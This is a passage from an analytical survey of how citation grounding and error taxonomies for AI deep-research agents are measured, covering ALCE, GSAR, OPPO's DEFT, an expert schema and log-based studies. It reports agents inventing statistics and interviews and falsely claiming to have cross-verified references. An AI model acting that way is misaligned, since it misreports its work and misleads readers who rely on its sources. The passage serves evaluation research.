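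"Grounding" can also describe how a system is built. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of strictness. Under best-effort grounding, the model has the evidence but may ignore it. Soft grounding discourages unsupported claims through training or revision, and hard grounding requires the system to support, revise or withhold each claim. A system with best-effort grounding can write a fully supported answer, so readers can't infer a particular answer's score from the label.

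### Citation recall and citation precision

Checks against the cited page usually derive from ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers automatically. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim and lets it cite up to three 100-word passages. A classifier then judges whether the cited text entails the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the text is.

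- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over all sentences, so an uncited sentence counts as a failure.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the sentence alone and the other cited passages entail it without its help. The answer's precision is the average over all citations.

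Despite its name, citation recall doesn't measure whether an answer covers the relevant facts, which takes a separate test.

The rules are harsh on partial support. Suppose a sentence gives both the plant's opening date and its current workforce of 640, and cites page B along with a local history page that has only the date. Page B supports the whole sentence by itself, so ALCE counts the history page as irrelevant, although a reader might find a second source for the date useful. If the sentence cited only the history page, its recall and the citation's precision would both be 0.

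Gao and colleagues' human annotators could give a citation credit for partial support. This is one reason the classifier agreed with them less on precision (kappa 0.53) than on recall (0.70). The choice of scoring formula can affect results more than the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored gpt-3.5-turbo under ALCE's rules and under its own revision of them. Recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%, but precision rose from 39.5% to 72.3%.

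A poor answer can still get high citation scores. Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and got almost perfect citation scores. ALCE can detect such answers only through its separate measures of fluency and correctness.

### Scoring the plant example

The plant answer scores as follows against three evidence sets, if page A counts as support for claim 2 despite page B:

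| Claim | Does the cited page support it? | Does any retrieved page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in May 2019 | No | Yes, page B | Yes |
| 2. Employs 900 people | Yes, page A | Yes, page A | No |
| 3. County's largest plant | No citation | No | Yes |
| 4. Will close in 2028 | No citation | No | No |
| Share that passes | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

Only claim 4 fails every test. Claim 2, the only claim that passes the citation test, is false.

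The last column represents a check against the whole web, assuming the checker reaches the right answer. Checking only whether some page on the web supports a claim would be too weak, because page A is on the web and supports claim 2. A web checker has to weigh the pages against each other, and it can still get the answer wrong.

Under ALCE's rules, citation recall is 1/4 and citation precision is 1/2. Moving claim 1's citation from page A to page B would raise recall to 2/4 and precision to 2/2. The answer would be easier to check, but it would still contain both false claims.

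### Separating bad citations from missing evidence

A failed citation check doesn't show whether the agent invented the claim or lost track of its source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) adapted citation recall to deep-research systems and then tried to distinguish these two cases.

This version replaces ALCE's classifier with an LLM judge. The judge first checks whether a sentence needs a citation and matches citations to it by meaning, because reports don't attach one to every sentence. On 20 research tasks, three leading open-source systems had citation recalls of 58.7% (Nvidia's AI-Q), 28.5% (MS-Agent) and 7.1% (TrajectoryKit).

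To explain the failures, they compare each agent's sentences with the inputs that this agent received, which requires a complete enough log. The judge looks for supporting passages in the inputs, and the sentence gets one of four error labels if something is wrong:

- "Hallucination" means that the inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- "Uncited input reliance" means that they do, but only with the help of material that had no citation when the agent received it.
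- "Uncited output" means that cited inputs support the sentence, but the agent left out the citation.
- "Insufficient citations" means that the agent cited something, but not enough to cover the inputs it needed.

If we treat the plant agent as a single agent with the two pages as its inputs, claim 1 has insufficient citations, claim 2 has no error, and claims 3 and 4 are hallucinations, even though claim 3 is true. This scheme also counts a sentence as a hallucination if the inputs support only part of it. But an agent that repeats something a subagent made up isn't hallucinating, because the method traces the error back to the subagent.

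The types of error differed greatly between the systems. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were labeled as hallucinations and the rest as citation errors. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attributed to a real source. Better citation would therefore fix most of AI-Q's errors but very few of TrajectoryKit's.

Hirsch and colleagues tested a fix for AI-Q by telling its lead agent not to use information without citations. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 tasks, which is encouraging but not conclusive because each figure has a standard error of more than three points. The automatic method's labels are also imperfect, matching the human annotators' final label on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q (kappa 0.62).

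### Whether the model used the page it cites

A citation can point to a page that supports the claim even if the model never used that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the page supports the statement. They call it faithful if three conditions hold:

1. The page is among those the model retrieved.
2. The page supports the statement.
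3. The page causally affected the statement.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document gives the answer, Berlin, and the model cites it. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If the model already had the answer and then looked for a document that matched it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text in both cases.

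Wallat and colleagues also say that citations added after the answer is written are unfaithful by design. This would include the citations in Anthropic's research system, which a separate agent adds. But Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness by the link between a statement and a page, and a citation added later can still point to the page the model used. It would be more accurate to say that such a system does not guarantee that its citations are faithful.

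Researchers tested Command R+, a model built to answer from documents, for post-rationalization by having it answer real search questions with citations. They then copied a short cited phrase from each answer onto the end of another document and asked again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of a document, for example, shouldn't make the model cite it for a fact about penguins. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model hadn't cited before, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

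Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a control with no planted words. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. With planted words, a small open model cited such documents somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers, but without them the rate was 100%. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

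Their main measure comes from planting words in retrieved documents that the model hadn't cited for the claim. The model moved its citation to the altered document in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

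Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their test doesn't establish that. It measures how often a few planted words can move a citation, and the original citation to the Ledger article may have been faithful. Conversely, a model that answers from memory and then picks a supporting page by its meaning would pass the test. They also mention a more innocent explanation, that the planted words really are in the passage and the model was told to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explains the result.

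The test does show that the model partly chooses its citations by matching words. Rewarding the model for correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan compared it with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it this way. None was detectably better, and one was 3 points worse on the web-text questions. The study could have detected differences of about 7 points. However, it gave every model the same five passages and switched off searching, so the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

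Wallat and colleagues suggest another check, which is to change the relevant fact on the cited page and run the agent again. If someone changed 900 to 850 on page A and the plant agent then wrote 850, page A would clearly have influenced claim 2. If the agent still wrote 900 and cited page A, it must have got the number elsewhere. This check requires control of the pages and at least one more run, so it is impractical for an ordinary reader or for an audit of finished reports.

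### Weighting the evidence

All the scores so far count supported claims equally. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) proposes a score that depends on the kind of evidence. It is meant for agents that investigate faults in computer systems, where a reading from a monitoring tool should count for more than a guess about the cause.

An LLM judge sorts the claims into four classes: grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K). A complementary claim offers a different explanation that doesn't conflict with the others. Each claim also has a weight for its type of evidence, such as 1.00 for a direct match with a tool's output, 0.95 for specific data and 0.60 for an inference. If W is the total weight of a class, the score is:

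S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ × W(X) + W(K))

The default for ρ, the "contradiction penalty", is 0.5. In Kamelhar's example, a report contains two grounded claims (weights 1.00 and 0.95), an ungrounded inference (0.60), a complementary claim (0.85) and a contradicted inference (0.60):

S = (1.95 + 0.85) / (1.95 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.85) = 2.80 / 3.70 ≈ 0.76

The system accepts a report that scores at least 0.80. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, as this report's is, the system rewrites the summary from the same evidence. If the score is below 0.65, it investigates again.

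Unlike a yes-or-no label, GSAR distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence and links the result to a repair. Oddly, though, its formula counts a contradicted claim only half as much against the report as an ungrounded one of the same type. With equal weights, the plant answer scores 0.29 if the judge marks claim 2 as contradicted and 0.25 if the judge marks it as ungrounded. Setting ρ to 1 would remove the difference, and only a value above 1, which the definition rules out, would penalize the contradiction more. The weights also cancel out when every claim is grounded, so a report made up entirely of supported inferences gets the same perfect score as one made up of tool readings.

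The complementary class can hide a lack of evidence. Kamelhar ran GSAR, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, on 200 claims from FEVER, a public dataset in which people have labelled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. GSAR passed 100 claims, but only 18 when complementary claims counted as ungrounded. Kamelhar takes this as support for the extra class, but a higher pass rate isn't an improvement if the extra claims have no evidence behind them. FEVER has no complementary label, and Opus put 44% of the claims labelled as lacking enough information into that class.

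GSAR also put only 6% to 31% of the refuted claims into its contradicted class, depending on the judge and the set-up. Ragas' faithfulness metric gave a low score to 63% of them, and HHEM-2.1-Open, which was trained on FEVER, gave a low score to all of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR because it may mark a refuted claim as ungrounded rather than contradicted, while the other two only have to give the claim a low score.

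Nobody has yet compared GSAR's scores with human judgements. Kamelhar instead had Opus grade 50 cases from each of two set-ups. For single claims, Opus's grades and GSAR's scores had a correlation of 0.53. For summaries written to include overconfident claims, which are closer to what a checker has to catch in practice, the correlation was −0.24, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. One cause was that GSAR's judge, GPT-5.4, often marked statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications.

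## Categories drawn from finished reports and expert review

A definition of hallucination or groundedness covers only some of the errors a report can contain. An agent can also misread the question, pad its answer or skip part of the task. To find out which errors occur, some researchers read many answers, note what is wrong with each, and only then sort their notes into categories.

Two teams have drawn error categories from finished reports or answers. Researchers at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, covered about 1,000 long reports by having language models do most of the reading. A team from the University of Minnesota and NASA asked scientists to read short answers about the scientists' own papers.

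### How OPPO built its taxonomy

OPPO's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) introduces a benchmark, FINDER, and a taxonomy of failures, DEFT. FINDER has 100 research tasks and 419 checklist items for grading the results. Many of the tasks are harder versions of those in DeepResearch Bench. For example, one DeepResearch Bench task is a one-sentence question about how the need for closure (a dislike of ambiguity) affects people's acceptance of misinformation. The FINDER version requires a paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals.

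To build DEFT, OPPO used grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Its categories are supposed to come from the data and not from a theory chosen beforehand. It has three steps:

1. In open coding, coders read each record and give every problem a short label. OPPO used five language models as coders: DeepSeek, Qwen and versions of Claude, Grok and Gemini. For each record, a model also wrote a "failure report" on what had gone wrong and why, to help the coders. OPPO then merged similar labels and dropped rare ones until 51 concepts were left.
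2. In axial coding, coders group related concepts. People and models reduced the 51 concepts to 14 categories in three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records and then spent about five hours discussing their differences.
3. In selective coding, coders look for the few themes that tie the categories together. OPPO settled on reasoning, retrieval and generation.

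The results of the first step varied widely with the model doing the coding. From one batch of records, DeepSeek produced 197 concepts, while Grok and Claude produced 17 each. The five models produced more than 1,500 concepts across both batches, so the final list depended heavily on how these were merged.

OPPO gave its coders three "seed" concepts from earlier research. One of these, Failure to Understand Requirements, became a final category with almost the same definition. The other two, about agents that write from memory when they should search and agents that ignore the required format, closely resemble categories in the final list. These three final categories make up about 38% of all the failures that OPPO labelled. They may simply be common errors, but the coders were looking for them from the start.

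### The 14 categories

The percentages below are shares of all labelled failures.

| Group | Category | What the agent does wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.14%) | Failure to Understand Requirements | Responds to keywords and misses what the user needs | 10.55% |
| | Lack of Analytical Depth | Stays on the surface of a complex problem | 11.09% |
| | Limited Analytical Scope | Covers only some sides of the problem | 0.90% |
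| | Rigid Planning Strategy | Keeps to its plan when circumstances change | 5.60% |
| Retrieval (33.10%) | Insufficient External Information Acquisition | Gathers too little and relies on memory | 16.30% |
| | Information Handling Deficiency | Doesn't extract or use key information from its sources | 2.26% |
| | Information Integration Failure | Combines sources or sections inconsistently | 2.91% |
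| | Information Representation Misalignment | Doesn't distinguish strong evidence from weak | 2.91% |
| | Verification Mechanism Failure | Doesn't check sources or data before writing | 8.72% |
| Generation (38.76%) | Redundant Content Piling | Pads the report with repetition | 2.51% |
| | Structural Organization Dysfunction | Scatters material that belongs together | 2.26% |
| | Content Specification Deviation | Uses the wrong style, tone or format | 10.73% |
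| | Deficient Analytical Rigor | Is vague or overconfident, or leaves out uncertainty | 4.31% |
| | Strategic Content Fabrication | Invents plausible methods, data or cases | 18.95% |

The 18.95% figure for fabrication is a share of all failures, not of reports. If the average report had three different failures, for example, about 57% of reports would contain a fabrication.

OPPO illustrates fabrication with an essay by the model Kimi K2 on the investors Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. Kimi wrote that Duan's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023, and that Munger had an internal rule limiting leverage to half of the largest historical market fall. OPPO calls the return "likely fabricated" because Duan is a private investor whose detailed results aren't generally public. That is a reasonable guess, but comparing the essay with the pages Kimi had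 retrieved would be a better test.

The example of the second-largest category, Insufficient External Information Acquisition, is a literature review by the open-source agent OpenManus. The review was about horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genes between species, in plants and animals. The task called for recent findings from 2016 to 2025, but most of the sources OpenManus cited dated from 2015 or earlier.

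The tasks may have raised the share of fabrication. One requires interviews with five to eight industry experts, and another asks for user interviews and performance benchmarks. An agent that can only search and write can't conduct interviews, so it must either say so or make them up. In a similar case, Perplexity's agent planned a statistical survey of 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors, couldn't access the databases it needed, and filled in every planned section anyway. People who ask only for information that is on the web might see less fabrication than OPPO did.

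### Intent and overlap

The word "strategic" implies that the agent fabricates on purpose, and OPPO says in its definition that the invented material serves "to create a false impression of credibility". Some press coverage took this literally. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* says that the system gave the 30.2% return "to feign competence".

Researchers can't tell from a finished report whether the model was deceiving or guessing. A model might write the same sentence because investment essays usually contain such figures, or because its training rewarded guessing, as in Kalai and colleagues' account. To tell the difference, researchers would need at least the model's reasoning, or an experiment that changes what the model gains by guessing.

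The categories also overlap. To illustrate Verification Mechanism Failure, OPPO uses a report on AI-assisted psychotherapy that lists 24 references. Several had dead links or pointed to database entries that don't exist, yet the agent claimed to have cross-verified all 24. The agent clearly didn't check its references, but a reference to a non-existent entry also fits the definition of fabrication.

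The definitions of three more categories refer to a lack of support or verification: Insufficient External Information Acquisition, Information Integration Failure and Deficient Analytical Rigor. Together, the five categories account for 51% of the labelled failures and are split between retrieval and generation. Generation has the larger total by 5.66 percentage points, but the two groups would have tied if labellers had put 15% of the fabrication labels under Verification Mechanism Failure instead. OPPO's finding that generation has the largest share of failures is therefore sensitive to how labellers chose between these two categories.

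OPPO tested its labels on reports by OpenManus and WebThinker, two agents whose records it had not used to build the taxonomy. Four experts labelled the reports, and OPPO compared their labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.82 for OpenManus and 0.85 for WebThinker. Holding back two agents was a good choice because it tested the categories on new material.

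OPPO reports an alpha for each of the three groups, not for each of the 14 categories. Suppose an expert marks an invented figure as Deficient Analytical Rigor and Gemini marks it as Strategic Content Fabrication. Both categories are in the generation group, so a comparison by group would count this as agreement. OPPO's description doesn't make clear whether it compared labels this way. Either way, the published figures don't show whether people can reliably tell fabrication from similar categories.

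The overlap also makes OPPO's correlations hard to interpret. Reports with too little outside information also tended to contain fabrications, and OPPO concludes that poor retrieval leads to fabrication. This is plausible, because an agent without evidence may invent figures. But the same correlation would appear if labellers often gave both labels to the same passage.

### Labelling without the sources

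OPPO's published labelling tool gives a model the question and the finished report, but not the pages the agent retrieved or a log of its searches, so the model has to infer what happened during retrieval. In the gene-transfer review, OpenManus may never have searched for recent papers, or it may have searched badly, or found some and left them out. These faults need different fixes, which is one reason other researchers draw their categories from logs.

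Judging fabrication this way is even riskier, as OPPO's own example shows. OPPO prints in full one failure report, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about an agent's comparison of database plugins for Obsidian, a note-taking app. The report's main charge is that the agent fabricated facts by inventing an official plugin called Bases and giving "entirely false" dates for when two older plugins were archived, including July 28, 2025 for one called Database Folder.

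The agent was right about Bases and about that date. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announces Bases as a new core plugin on August 18, 2025. The project page for the older plugin, RafaelGB's *Database folder plugin*, has a notice that the owner archived it on July 28, 2025. Gemini was presumably trained before these events, and it classified them as fabricated. Gemini's output suggested that the agent had invented Bases by blending users' wishes for such a feature into a plausible name.

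Gemini wrote this report to help build the categories, not to count failures, and one example can't show how common such mistakes are. But a model that labels failures with OPPO's tool also gets no sources to check claims against. People use search agents partly to find out what has happened since a model was trained, and a judge that relies on what it learned in training will tend to mistake these recent facts for fabrications. The 18.95% therefore probably includes some true claims.

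### Reading the scores

OPPO converts the number of failures in each category into a score:

S = D × cos((E / D) × (π / 2))

D is the number of reports and E is the number that have the failure. With 100 reports, the scores are:

| Reports with the failure | Reports without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 95 | 99.7 |
| 10 | 90 | 98.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 95.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 15.6 |

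The curve is almost flat when failures are rare. OPPO intended this, to avoid exaggerating small differences between categories in which agents already do well. That may be sensible for padding, but it understates differences in fabrication too much. An agent that fabricates in 10 reports out of 100 scores less than one point below an agent that fabricates in 5. An agent that fabricates in half of its reports still scores 70.7.

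Readers can convert a single score back into a number of failures, but not an average score. For the same total of 20 failures across two categories, the average is 98.8 if each category has 10 and 97.6 if one has all 20. E also can't be larger than D, so a report counts at most once in each category, however many invented figures it contains.

FINDER's score for overall report quality is easy to misread for another reason. A judge model rates each report and a reference report on the same task, and the score is:

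Score = report's rating / (report's rating + reference's rating)

A report exactly as good as the reference therefore gets 50 points out of 100. The Decoder writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research came first but "only scored 51 out of 100 points". The same system also wrote the reference reports, so it should score about 50 when compared with itself.

Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support their statements, is easier to interpret. OpenAI's o3 did best, with nearly 66%. But the checker couldn't open some pages, because sites blocked it, connections timed out or the agent had given a bad address. For several agents, OPPO got no valid citation results.

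### Scientists reading about their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied far fewer answers, but the reviewers knew the sources thoroughly. Two NASA scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on each answer. A model developer, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a third scientist helped sort the errors.

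Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model, wrote the answers using up to 60 sentences retrieved from the papers. It couldn't search the web, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often deep-research agents make errors. The kinds of error it made are more likely to apply to agents, because they also have to read papers and combine information from them.

The scientists and the developer noticed different things. Of the 49 labels from open coding, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15, and only the developer used 14. When the system described the testing of a set of microphones, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist also saw that the order of the tests was wrong. The scientists often called answers "misleading", but the team dropped this label because many errors can mislead a reader. OPPO could have dropped "strategic" for a similar reason, since that label describes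 a supposed motive rather than what is wrong with the text.

The final schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories:

- **Incorrect answers** are wrong in whole or in part, for example because the model misread the paper, contradicted itself or mixed up its references.
- **Hallucinations** include invented terms, numbers, equations, citations, and page or table numbers.
- **Incomplete answers** miss the main point, ignore a section or a whole paper, or lack necessary detail.
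- **Question interpretation** errors occur when the model misunderstands the question or answers a different one.
- **Synthesis issues** include discussing each paper in isolation, confusing the order of events and crediting a finding to the wrong paper.
- **Formatting issues** include wordiness and incorrect notation.
- **System failures** occur when the search step misses the relevant passage or the model can't read a figure.

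As in DEFT, an answer can have several labels, and some errors would fit more than one category. For instance, when asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "blade-vortex interaction", a source of helicopter noise, and then discussed the wrong part of the theory. Martin-Boyle and colleagues count the false expansion as a hallucination, but it is also an incorrect answer.

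### What the experts missed

Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tested the schema on ten other scientists and engineers. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers and then went through a checklist of more than 30 questions based on the schema. The table shows how many of the ten noted selected errors at each stage:

| Error | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
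|---|---|---|
| Misread the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Discussed papers in isolation | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Only one expert noticed invented citation details unprompted, even though the answers were about the experts' own work, and that expert found them by chance because their own name was wrong. With the checklist, eight experts noticed them, although the text of the paper names only five of the eight. The checklist always came second, so some of the increase could be due to a second look. But a second look should also have helped the experts find more invented terms and numbers, and they found no more. Only one expert had noticed invented terms at first, and only one had noticed invented numbers. The checklist's specific question about citations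 therefore probably explains the increase.

If people overlook false citations to their own papers, labellers reading about someone else's subject will probably overlook more. A low count of citation errors in a taxonomy based on open-ended reading may therefore only mean that nobody told the labellers to check the citations.

Hallucinations were a fairly small share of the errors in this study. They were most common on questions that asked the system to evaluate research critically, where they made up 15% of errors. Incorrect and incomplete answers together made up 50%. Fabrication is at the top of OPPO's list, but the two results don't conflict, because the studies used different systems, tasks and definitions.

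### Errors that DEFT does not name

Several of the experts' categories have no clear equivalent in DEFT. The most important is misattribution. Their schema has separate entries for mixing up references and for crediting findings to the wrong paper. DEFT covers missing, unreliable and invented sources, but none of its definitions mentions a real source attached to the wrong claim.

DEFT also has no category for misreading a source, the only error that all ten experts reported. Information Handling Deficiency comes closest, but it mainly covers failures to use information, and it makes up only 2.26% of OPPO's labels. A reader can't spot a misreading without opening the source, and OPPO's tool doesn't give the model the source.

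The experts also caught the system falsely claiming that information was missing. When asked what type of microphone array the researchers had developed, it replied that the text didn't explicitly state it, although the purpose of the paper was to explain the array. Several experts praised the system for admitting what it couldn't do, and someone who hadn't read the paper might have praised this answer too, mistaking a retrieval failure for honest caution.

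An answer can also fail to address the question even when every sentence in it is true, which makes the error easy to miss. One expert asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics and got an answer about their properties and uses instead. "None of it's wrong," the expert said. DEFT would put this under Failure to Understand Requirements, along with much cruder misunderstandings.

Some categories depend on the reader as much as on the answer. Some experts wanted full technical detail, while others called the same amount wordy. OPPO's labellers may likewise reasonably disagree about whether to choose Lack of Analytical Depth or Redundant Content Piling.

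In the plant answer, claim 1 gives the right opening date but cites the wrong page. This is reference confusion in the experts' schema, but a labeller using DEFT would have to interpret one of its retrieval categories loosely to cover it. Claim 2, the outdated workforce figure, fits Information Handling Deficiency well. OPPO's example of this category is an agent that used a 2017 report on high-speed trains to estimate how often subway trains need new contact strips, even though it had also cited a 2023 paper about wear on a subway line.

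Claims 3 and 4 have no support in either page, so both could count as fabrication in DEFT, where the test is whether content is "plausible but unfounded". The experts' schema defines a hallucination as plausible information that is factually incorrect or completely fabricated. Claim 4 qualifies because it is false, but claim 3 is true and qualifies only if an agent can fabricate something that happens to be right.

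## Categories drawn from execution logs

In 2026, three teams published error taxonomies based on agents' execution logs. Labellers who can read these logs have to guess much less about retrieval than those who see only the finished report.

### Failed runs next to human solutions

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied the failures of one agent, Cognitive Kernel-Pro, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model. The agent attempted 90 tasks that involved combining facts from several sources. It took 2,997 actions in total, between 2 and 156 per run, and got about 46 tasks wrong.

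Two annotators compared each failed run with a person's solution to the same task. They noted every "error point", meaning a specific mistake such as using an invalid source or misreading an instruction. The final list had 555, or about 12 per failed run. Two researchers then grouped a sample of 50 and revised the groups over several rounds, ending with thirteen subclasses in five classes:

- Finding sources: the agent consults the wrong evidence, or relies on generic searches and secondary sources.
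- Reasoning: it draws a conclusion too early, misinterprets evidence, or makes a hallucinated or overconfident claim.
- Problem understanding: it misreads the task or drifts away from it.
- Action errors: it formats an action wrongly or uses the wrong tool for the type of content.
- Max step reached: it runs out of steps.

Errors in finding sources were the most common, followed by errors in reasoning. The last class, running out of steps, is a way for a run to end rather than a mistake in itself. Wan and colleagues note that it often follows from an early mistake, so a single mistake can put a run in two classes.

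The instructions may also have shaped the classes. They listed "finding sources" and "problem understanding" among the things annotators should focus on, and both phrases became class names. OPPO's seed concepts may have shaped DEFT's categories in the same way.

On average, 63% of one annotator's error points overlapped with the other's, which Wan and colleagues call relatively high. But the final list kept every point that either annotator had noted. If their two lists were about equally long, roughly 300 of the 555 points came from only one of them. Those points may still be correct, since the average log ran to 8.2 million tokens and anyone would miss things in a record that long. But having so many of them suggests that a third annotator would have added many more, and that the number of errors counted in a run depends heavily on how many people look for them. The 63% measures agreement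 only on the error points, and the paper gives no figure for agreement on their classes.

Wan and colleagues built the taxonomy to improve an automatic checker, DeepVerifier. One model summarizes the run, looks for behaviour that matches an error in the taxonomy, and writes up to three narrow questions, such as whether a source contains a particular claim. An agent looks up the answers to these questions, and a judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4. The idea is that checking a few doubtful points is easier than solving the whole task again.

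They compared DeepVerifier with two reduced versions on 90 runs from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The published percentages work out as follows:

| Version | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Without the agent that looks things up | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |
| Without the narrow questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |

The full version caught the most errors but also rejected more correct answers. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the taxonomy. The version without narrow questions omitted the whole step that uses the taxonomy, so it may have done worse because it lost the questions, the taxonomy or both. A fairer test would replace only the list of errors with an instruction to look for anything suspicious. Without that test, we don't know whether the thirteen subclasses helped or whether any three pointed questions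 would have worked as well.

### System-level and task-level errors

Yu and colleagues begin by separating problems with tools from problems with research. System-level errors are failed or misdirected tool calls. Task-level errors are failures of searching, reading or writing that occur even when the tools work. Search agents and deep-research agents share the system-level list but have different task-level ones:

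| Level | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System: tool call | Tool call parsing failure | The agent writes a call that the software can't read |
| | Incorrect tool name | It calls a tool that doesn't exist |
| System: web search | Call formatting error | It omits a required argument or adds an invalid one |
| | Tool-function mismatch | It uses a tool for the wrong job, such as a search engine to open a page |
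| | Irrelevant query | It enters its own thoughts or instructions as a search |
| | Domain tool misalignment | It picks an unsuitable specialized tool, such as a Wikipedia search for a preprint's ID |
| | Syntactical query failure | It writes a query so garbled that nothing matches |
| System: web fetch | Unsupported content modality | The content is in a format the agent can't read, such as video |
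| | Non-existent page | The link is dead |
| | Anti-scraping blockers | The site blocks automated visitors |
| Task: search | Observation neglect | The agent retrieves the evidence but doesn't use it |
| | Surface-level skimming | It relies on snippets and doesn't open the pages |
| | Premature stopping | It answers before it has all the evidence |
| | Rabbit hole trap | It spends several steps on irrelevant pages or goes round in circles |
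| | Ineffective query | It searches too broadly or keeps repeating a failed query |
| Task: research | Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias | It leaves conflicts between sources unresolved and favours early or prominent ones |
| | Synthesis hallucination | It fills gaps with content that the retrieved sources don't support |
| | Goal drifting | It loses track of what the user asked for |

The separation is useful because a blocked page and a careless reading can look the same in the final answer. The boundary between the levels isn't always clear, though. Yu and colleagues also describe an irrelevant query as one that drifts from the agent's current sub-goal, and such a query is hard to distinguish from an ineffective query at the other level.

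They counted system-level errors step by step for one open model, MiroThinker, on four sets of search questions. GPT-5 was the judge.

| Questions | Steps without a system-level error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.1% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | 78.8% | 42% |
| XBench-DS | 62.8% | 73% |
| GAIA | 27.9% | 63% |

The agent made more errors on GAIA than on BrowseComp but still did better on it. BrowseComp asks for facts that are very hard to find, so an agent can use its tools correctly and still fail. Most of the faulty steps on GAIA were also easy to recover from. About three quarters were tool-function mismatches or domain tool misalignments. In a typical mismatch, the agent tries to open a page by pasting its address into Google. This wastes a step, but the agent can open the page in the next one.

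Comparing runs that ended in right and wrong answers on the same questions would better test whether these errors matter. Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their figures show that a high number of faulty steps doesn't reliably predict a failed run.

Some faulty steps aren't the agent's fault either. On BrowseComp, sites that blocked the agent account for a third of the faulty steps. The 1,163 domain tool misalignments on GAIA are also questionable. Yu and colleagues say they gave their search agents only two tools, one to search and one to fetch pages, but their published prompt has the judge compare each step with a list of seven, including two for Wikipedia and one for archived pages. If the agents had only two, the judge may have penalized them for not using tools they didn't have.

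### A judge that knew the answer

For task-level errors, GPT-5 labelled the run as a whole. (PING, a later taxonomy, comes with checks on every claim and action.) The table compares the percentage of runs without a task-level error with the percentage of right answers, for MiroThinker and GPT-5-mini:

| Questions | MiroThinker: no error | MiroThinker: right | GPT-5-mini: no error | GPT-5-mini: right |
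|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 17% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| BrowseComp-zh | 45% | 42% | 27% | 29% |
| GAIA | 62% | 63% | 51% | 56% |
| XBench-DS | 72% | 73% | 19% | 41% |

For MiroThinker, the two figures never differ by more than three points. Yu and colleagues take the close match as confirmation that their taxonomy is valid. But the judge's published prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction to label a run "SUCCESS" if the agent found everything needed to match that answer. A judge with those instructions will mostly label right answers as successes and wrong ones as failures, so the figures would match just as closely if the error categories were useless.

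The published prompt can't be the exact one they used, because it omits two categories in their taxonomy, observation neglect and surface-level skimming, and adds one that isn't in it, "information missing". In one worked example, though, the judge considers both omitted categories and refers to the correct answer by name. So whichever version they used, the judge seems to have had access to the outcome.

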